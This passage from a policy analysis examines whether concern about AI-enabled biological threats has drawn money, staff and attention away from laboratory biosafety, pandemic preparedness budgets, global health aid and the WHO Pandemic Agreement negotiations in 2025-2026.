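The text supports some of the complaints Gillum and Vogel had made that spring. Institutions must set up a new review panel of at least five experts, alongside their existing biosafety committees. One passage requires this only of institutions whose work could become dangerous gain-of-function research, while another requires it of any institution with federal life-science funding. A university lawyer would probably assume the stricter reading, so a small college might have to staff a panel even if it does no research that the panel would need to review.

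NIH's separate reform proposal, *Request for Comment* (2026), includes more of what biosafety officers asked for. It would replace guidelines that are nearly 50 years old, cover all biohazards, and cut red tape for low-risk research. Institutions would have to report any confirmed or possible laboratory-acquired infection, any release that might endanger the community, and any incident at the two highest of the four containment levels. That would make the record of accidents more complete, though many near misses in ordinary laboratories would presumably still go unreported.

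AI concerns don't seem to have done much to help or hold back any of these rules. Most of the political pressure came from the argument over COVID-19's origin. AI was an addition, covered by a recommendation in 2024 and a monitoring group in 2026. Neither the July policy nor NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the notice that alerted the agency's grantees, connects the delay to AI. Officials may have spent time on AI that they would otherwise have spent on laboratories, but the documents contain no evidence of it.

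### GovAI's case for accidents

A complaint about misplaced attention does come from within AI policy. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that people assessing AI's biological risks have looked mostly at deliberate misuse and should give more weight to accidents. (GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, is a British research organisation.)

GovAI bases its case on three observations. Laboratory accidents are a persistent, well-documented source of harm in both legitimate research and secret weapons programmes. AI is making advanced biology easier and drawing more people into it, which may raise the total number of accidents. AI may also spread the work to what GovAI calls grey-zone actors: hobbyists, new companies and poorly funded laboratories that handle dangerous materials with little safety capacity and mostly mean no harm.

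The second observation is partly arithmetic. If AI doubles the number of experiments and the chance of an accident in each one stays the same, the expected number of accidents doubles. But that chance might rise if newcomers do more of the work, or fall if robots take over tasks in which people now prick themselves with needles. Nobody can say which effect would be larger without a decent record of accidents and near misses, and Gillum and Vogel describe how poor the existing record is. The evidence therefore doesn't support a much stronger claim than GovAI's "may."

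GovAI proposes four measures to start with:

1. Developers should require proof of biosafety standards before they give anyone access to AI models with high-risk biological capabilities, and suppliers of other controlled tools that pose biological risks should do the same.
2. A central registry should collect incidents and near misses in AI-enabled biology, using common categories and building on existing reporting systems.
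3. Insurers, grant-makers and investors should take biosafety standards into account before they back a project.
4. Self-driving laboratories, where software plans experiments and robots carry them out, should have standards for physical containment and rules for when an experiment must stop for human review.

The first measure could give biosafety officers some of the authority they lack, because a research team that wanted a powerful model would need their approval. That would be crowding in, but if the certificate became another form to file, officers would spend even more time proving compliance, which they already complain about.

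### Pandemics first

Before GovAI published its agenda, health-security researchers Jaspreet Pannu, Tom Inglesby and colleagues had argued for a different order of priorities. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield et al., 2025), they call for developers and governments to test AI models first for abilities that could help cause a pandemic. They concede that this departs from traditional biosafety practice, which gives more attention to common accidents with smaller consequences.

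Their reason is the scale of harm. A toxin or a non-contagious germ can hurt many people, but only those exposed to it, while a contagious pathogen can keep spreading until it overwhelms hospitals and forces governments to impose severe restrictions. Testing a model for every way it could contribute to an accident or crime would also be very hard, so they would focus limited effort on the worst outcomes. They want models tested for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a virus more transmissible, rather than for knowledge of particular germs on a list, because a list can't cover pathogens that don't exist yet.

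This conflicts with GovAI's position less than it first appears to. Pannu and Inglesby's group rank dangers by how much harm they could do, whether or not anyone intends it, and they count both accidents and misuse among the ways research can lead to disaster. On their ranking, the accidental escape of a contagious engineered virus belongs near the top, and a deliberate poisoning with a toxin comes lower. GovAI accepts that most laboratory accidents do limited harm and that biosafety can't replace measures aimed at rare catastrophes. The two groups also address different problems, since Pannu and Inglesby's group is deciding what to test in an AI model and GovAI is considering how to run a laboratory.

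They would disagree over where a regulator with a small staff should begin. One answer is to record small accidents, because the same faults, such as poor training or a broken seal, can cause a large accident when the organism is more dangerous. That seems right for laboratories, but it is less useful for an AI model, whose most dangerous ability may appear without a milder version showing up first.

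In a 2024 *Nature* article, *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues), some of the same researchers had already urged governments to decide faster which risks deserve most attention, and to draw on decades of experience with dangerous biological research when doing so.

### The AI-designed viruses

The AI-designed bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) that Moulange used as his main example show how well the rules for AI and the rules for experiments fit together. According to Zimmer (2026), a genome model called Evo generated about 700,000 candidate genomes. The researchers made DNA for 285 of them, put it into bacteria, and got 16 working viruses.

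The team's most important safety decision, made before any laboratory work, was to train Evo without data on viruses that infect people or on similar viruses of animals, plants and fungi, so that Evo couldn't design a threat to humans. No rule required this, and Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called the precaution commendable because researchers "don't get any guidance from anywhere" on what to do.

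The July 2026 policy doesn't change that, because it prohibits purely computational design only when an "entity of concern" is involved. The U.S. Government uses that phrase for foreign countries, institutions and individuals that it considers a risk, although Zimmer interprets it as a dangerous virus such as smallpox. An American team may therefore design almost anything on a computer. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the design or use it to alter an organism.

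At that point a researcher has to judge whether the new virus could become dangerous, which means answering Hanke's question in practice, "What is the risk of what I've never seen before?" Comparison with natural relatives helped in this case because the team had started from a bacteriophage that scientists have studied for almost a century. It would help less with a design that had no close relatives. The policy's definitions don't settle the matter either. They count anything that can harm a "living organism" as a biological agent, including a virus that kills bacteria. Most such work stays outside the ban because it doesn't meet the further test of serious harm to society, and applying that test takes expert judgement.

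In testimony to the House of Representatives in December 2025, Pannu (2025) recommended that NIH's biosafety overhaul address the use of AI to design biological agents and toxins. The draft that NIH published eight months later covers research "in laboratory settings". Under that wording, the policy would apply to an AI-designed pathogen once someone at an NIH-supported institution began to make it, and the model's developers would still decide what to leave out of its training data.

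## Whether money, people and policy attention have moved

Washington rewrote its laboratory rules with little reference to AI. Budgets, careers and treaty talks could still have suffered, and four kinds of evidence would help to show that concern about AI had crowded something out:

- AI work and the other work draw on the same budget or the same people.
- The loss comes after concern about AI took off in 2023.
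- The people who made the decision cite AI as a reason.
- Nothing else explains the loss better.

The Strategic National Stockpile, the US reserve of emergency medicines and equipment, is an older example of one biological threat crowding out others. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the government bought large quantities of anthrax vaccine. A congressional investigation in 2021 found that nearly half of the stockpile's budget over the previous decade had gone to one company's anthrax vaccine, which made that money unavailable for masks or flu drugs.

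Attention is harder to trace than money. A health minister who spends a week on AI briefings may never realize that she missed a meeting about flu. If nobody mentions AI when explaining why other biological work lost money, staff or attention, that is evidence against crowding out, but it doesn't rule it out.

### American preparedness budgets

In May 2025 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut $3.6 billion from programmes at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and to eliminate the agency's preparedness and response programme. According to CT Mirror (2026), the administration's stated reason was that states could do the work more effectively.

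Congress refused most of the preparedness cuts. President Trump signed the final health budget on 3 February 2026, a date recorded in the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*. Several programmes even gained a little. The table uses figures from ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request*, in millions of dollars. (ASPR, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, is the part of the health department that develops and stores emergency medicines. BARDA is its research arm, and Project BioShield buys the finished products.)

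| Budget line | 2025 | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 1,015 | 1,050 | 654 |
| Project BioShield | 825 | 850 | 725 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 980 | 1,000 | 938 |
| Pandemic influenza | 308 | 308 | 308 |
| Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense | 10 | 10 | 327 |
| Program Management and Operations | – | – | 290 |

The 2027 request for BARDA and BioShield is for roughly the amounts that Congress had just refused. But the cuts look larger in the table than they are, because some of the money would only move to other budget lines. ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request Highlights* explains that the stockpile's staff costs would move to a new management office, and that BARDA's intended results would stay the same. Together, BARDA, BioShield and the stockpile would lose $582 million, while the two lines that grow would gain $607 million.

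The $240 million Hospital Preparedness Program would be a clearer loss. The administration wants to end it and move related activities to a CDC programme, according to AABB's *President Trump Proposes Cuts to HHS Funding in 2027 Budget* (2026). ASPR's total funding would fall by $356 million.

The government can also cut programmes without a vote in Congress. In August 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., cancelled about $500 million of BARDA's work on mRNA vaccines, arguing that the vaccines didn't protect well enough against respiratory infections. The opinion article *US Biodefense Policy Under Scrutiny* (Infection Control Today, 2026) adds that CDC had stopped updating 38 of 82 databases it used to update monthly, most of them about vaccines.

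None of the reasons given for these cuts involves AI. AI also hasn't pushed natural disease down the government's list of priorities for emergency medicines. In its spending plan for 2025 to 2029, ASPR (2026) still puts emerging respiratory diseases and drug-resistant infections at the top, though it acknowledges that the stockpile's budget hasn't kept up with the cost of what it is supposed to hold.

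### The NIH leaders' essay

The same opinion article asks why an administration that believes COVID-19 came from a laboratory would weaken its defences against engineered viruses. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, and his deputy, Matthew Memoli, had offered an answer in a November 2025 City Journal essay. They argued that two decades of work had produced "a pandemic preparedness playbook that has failed catastrophically" and might even have caused the pandemic.

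Bhattacharya and Memoli described the playbook as three steps. Scientists collect viruses from wildlife in remote places. They test whether those viruses can infect human cells, sometimes modifying them to make infection more likely. Then drug companies develop and stockpile vaccines and treatments against the most threatening ones. Bhattacharya and Memoli considered every step dangerous, so in their view cutting the research is itself a way to prevent a pandemic.

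*A rebuttal to NIH leadership's screed against pandemic preparedness*, by Jeremy Faust and Angela Rasmussen, answered the essay sentence by sentence. Rasmussen, the virologist who accused AI people of promoting imaginary bioweapons, objected that the three steps describe only one strand of American planning, which also covers stockpiles, hospital capacity and advice to communities. She pointed out that NIH scientists were able to start designing a COVID-19 vaccine on 10 January 2020 because the agency had already paid for research on mRNA vaccines and on the related viruses that cause SARS and MERS. Faust, a physician who writes the newsletter Inside Medicine, compared the research to nuclear power, where the response to accidents is to improve safety rather than close every plant.

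Rasmussen is right that the essay mistakes a part for the whole. Her vaccine example strongly supports studying viruses that already infect people, but it gives weaker support for collecting unknown viruses from bats, the step that most worries critics of risky research. She argues, though, that nobody can tell which bat viruses threaten people without testing them.

The essay by Bhattacharya and Memoli fits the tests for crowding out better than anything officials have said about AI. They run NIH, which holds the budget, and they explain why they want to spend less on this work. None of the three steps they attack involves AI. NIH has since moved to drop biodefence and pandemic preparedness as a main focus of its infectious-disease institute. Such projects and work on emerging infections take up about a third of the institute's $6.6 billion budget. If that money goes elsewhere, fear of laboratory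 accidents will have helped to displace preparation for natural outbreaks.

### Health aid and spending on AI

The largest losses are in aid to poorer countries. Seth Berkley, former head of the vaccine alliance Gavi, cites estimates in the World Health Summit's *Without a comprehensive approach and investments in global health* that global health aid fell by 21% in 2025. American spending fell by more than $9 billion, or about 67%, and Britain, France and Germany also cut theirs.

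Congress voted for a smaller cut. In its 2026 budget, it gave the State Department's main global health account $9.4 billion, 6% less than the year before, according to KFF's *Global Health Funding in the FY 2026 National Security, Department of State* (2026). CDC's global health programmes kept their $693 million, according to KFF's *Global Health Funding in the FY 2026 Labor, Health and Human Services*. Most of the fall in American funding in 2025 came after the administration froze foreign aid and dismantled the US Agency for International Development.

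In Europe, military spending explains the fall in preparedness funding better than AI does. In February 2025 Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, told Parliament that he would pay for a bigger defence budget by cutting aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income. This is very clear evidence of crowding out, because Starmer himself linked the cut to the increase. The IPPS (2026), a secretariat that tracks progress towards faster vaccines, tests and treatments, also blames competing government priorities for shrinking investment in preparedness. Funding for treatments has fallen especially steeply.

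New spending on AI and biology is harder to add up, but the known sums are small by comparison. The federal AI testing that Nabi wants would cost $8–10 million a year, and investors have put about $49 million into three biosecurity start-ups, Valthos, Red Queen Bio and Aclid. Even if all of this were new money for AI risks, it would come to less than 1% of the fall in American health aid. AI companies' internal spending on biological safeguards could be much larger, but that money probably wouldn't have gone to public health otherwise.

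Crowding out is more plausible in philanthropy, because one foundation often pays for both AI-related and other biosecurity work. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded an exercise on AI and biology that Severance, O'Prey and colleagues ran for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, and described in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (2025). The foundation could have spent that money on respirators instead. But its biosecurity team also supports detecting pandemic pathogens and blocking their spread, according to *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026), and has recently published work on protective equipment. Showing that AI projects drew money away from these areas would require grant totals for each area since before 2023. A fall in their share of the foundation's biosecurity budget wouldn't be enough, because the whole budget might have grown.

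### People who left for AI

One of the anonymous experts interviewed by 80,000 Hours gave the most direct testimony about staff. This person knew several people who had left biosecurity entirely for AI work in the previous year, and thought losing many capable colleagues "might be a mistake if it lasts".

The same expert tentatively wanted more biosecurity people to switch to AI than had done so, and said that many colleagues had carried on with their existing work. The expert also didn't say that fear of AI-enabled bioweapons caused the departures. The people who left went into "AI work", which might have meant any part of a fast-growing field. Another interviewee had stayed in biosecurity and shifted focus towards AI, which is closer to the kind of displacement critics have in mind.

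One person's acquaintances can't show how large the loss was, or whether newcomers attracted by AI made up for it. A useful survey would track biosecurity specialists across jobs and count both arrivals and departures. It would also record what people had worked on before, because AI researchers can fill in for policy analysts more easily than for outbreak investigators.

Federal staffing figures show a much larger loss, with a different cause. HFMA's *Highlights of the Administration's FY 2027 Budget* (2026) reports that CDC has 3,000 fewer employees and NIH 4,300 fewer. These figures cover all staff, from scientists to administrators, so they don't measure the loss of biosecurity experts. The reductions came during the administration's reorganisation of the health department, which also shrank agencies with little connection to pandemics.

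### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

The WHO Pandemic Agreement is a good case for checking whether other biological risks lost policy attention, because governments were still negotiating it as AI gained attention. WHO's member states adopted the legally binding agreement on 20 May 2025, according to WHO's page on it. It commits governments to improve disease surveillance, strengthen health systems and their workforces, watch for diseases that pass between animals and people, and spread vaccine production across more regions.

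Under the central bargain of the WHO Pandemic Agreement, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In return, participating drug companies would aim to give WHO access to 20% of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests they make during a pandemic, at least half of that free. Countries can't sign the agreement until they finish an annex that sets out how this exchange will work, and the agreement takes effect only after 60 countries ratify it.

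Countries negotiating the pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement missed their first deadline, and in May 2026 gave themselves another year. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, describes two competing designs. The Africa Group wants countries that supply samples to keep control of them and of the raw data, with access through a network of national and regional institutions. The European Union would connect existing laboratories and databases under shared rules. Both designs include binding contracts, but the two sides disagree about how early the contracts should apply. More than 80 countries proposed standard contracts in December 2025, so that companies would have obligations as soon as they got access. The EU and other rich countries worry that this would slow early research, burden small firms and encourage scientists to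 avoid the system.

The argument continued through the autumn. When talks resumed in September, nearly every regional group that spoke asked for contracts (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). The EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, blamed ideological polarisation over access to pathogens (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*). Delegates were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover, and some told Ramakrishnan that they saw no reason to rush when so much was at stake (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

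The November round went better. Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, is quoted in News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) as reporting considerable progress on access and benefits. The annex is still unfinished, but governments have recommitted to completing it by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

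In Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026), Anne-Claire Amprou, the French diplomat who co-chaired the original negotiations, gives other reasons for the difficulty. Like the others cited here, she does not blame AI. She says wars and the American withdrawal from WHO repeatedly complicated those talks. She also fears that if negotiations go on too long, the diplomats and health experts who have been there from the start will leave.

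A comment by Lia Tadesse, a former Ethiopian health minister, suggests that crowding out could happen unnoticed in countries with few negotiators. Some rich countries sent 20 to 25 experts to the original talks, while an African country might send one or two. If a government with two negotiators also had to send someone to talks on AI and biology, it would have fewer people for other talks. But Tadesse doesn't say that this happened, and African governments coped with small delegations by negotiating as a group.

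The GPMB, the watchdog on pandemic preparedness, doesn't blame attention to AI either. Announcing its 2026 report, it said that geopolitical divisions, ecological disruption and global travel were offsetting a decade of improvements, while development aid fell to its lowest level since 2009. Mpox vaccines took almost two years to reach affected poor countries, compared with 17 months for COVID-19 vaccines. The board says AI could help monitor threats but could also weaken health security and widen gaps in access if governments don't regulate it well.

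### What AI has brought in

Some health leaders have used fear of AI to get people to listen to them. Berkley had complained that health experts felt out of place at the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of political and military leaders. Sania Nishtar, his successor at Gavi, said the prospect of bioweapons made by non-state groups drew the 2026 conference's attention to global health.

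In Gavi's *Preparing for AI-Enabled Bioweapons*, Nishtar argues that AI has made the threat far greater, but most of what she asks for would help against any outbreak. She wants regular emergency exercises, joint planning between researchers, regulators and manufacturers, and money that health agencies can draw on as soon as an outbreak begins. She also wants AI tools for detection and prediction. She blames the funding crisis on donors who have cut aid to invest in traditional defence, which matches Starmer's own explanation. Her essay uses concern about AI to draw attention to general preparedness, but it is still a request for money.

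The campaign for a large national biodefence programme has similarly adopted AI as a new reason for urgency. A US biodefence commission first proposed an "Apollo Program" in January 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) now argues that AI "fundamentally transforms the biological threat landscape".

CEPI, the vaccine coalition, now uses AI in its ordinary work. Cherian and Hebbeler's *Responsibly unleashing artificial intelligence in pandemic preparedness* describes projects that rank animal viruses by the danger they pose to people and look for vaccine targets against Nipah and Lassa, two natural diseases. These projects serve CEPI's older goal of producing a vaccine within 100 days of a new threat. CEPI's biosecurity staff also organise meetings and write principles on the misuse of protein-design tools. That takes time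 at an organisation whose main job is vaccines, so there may be a little crowding out alongside the benefits.

AI companies mostly offer their own technology. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) announced a programme with its sister company Isomorphic Labs and reported more than 15 partnerships over the previous year. DeepMind is using an AI agent to cut the cost of metagenomic surveillance, the broad search for pathogens that Britain's mSCAPE programme carries out. It also gives selected researchers access to its models for vaccine design, and Isomorphic has set up a unit to design drugs during outbreaks. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) presented the programme as a bet that models which create new biological risks can also help prevent them.

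OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) makes a similar offer, covering natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks. OpenAI says its early-warning work should strengthen existing surveillance institutions, "not displace them". But the company mainly promises access to models and expert help, and suggests that governments fund the testing facilities and support the manufacturing needed to use them. Neither company gave a sum for its programme.

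These tools could reduce the cost of surveillance, but the remaining costs would still need funding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city spends $100,000 a year on wastewater monitoring, including $20,000 on computer analysis. Software that halves the cost of analysis would save 10% of the budget. The city would still have to pay people to collect samples, run the sequencing machines and act on the results, so the saving is worth very little if it has already laid off its epidemiologists.

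Public money is more likely to reach these basic services. CDC's 2027 budget request includes a "Biothreat Radar" with metagenomic surveillance at ports of entry. Britain has gone further. The *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) progress report calls for faster development of defences against AI-assisted threats, alongside about £1 billion for pandemic preparedness and £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres. Officials have also expanded metagenomic surveillance and held the country's largest pandemic exercise.

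The government also cites COVID-19, animal diseases and drug resistance as reasons for that spending, so concern about AI can't explain all of it. The biggest share of the money for the centres, £1 billion, goes to Weybridge, home of the government's main animal-disease laboratories, which Britain had planned to rebuild before ChatGPT appeared. But Britain shows that a government can worry about AI-enabled attacks and also pay for general preparedness at home, even while it cuts health aid abroad to fund its armed forces.
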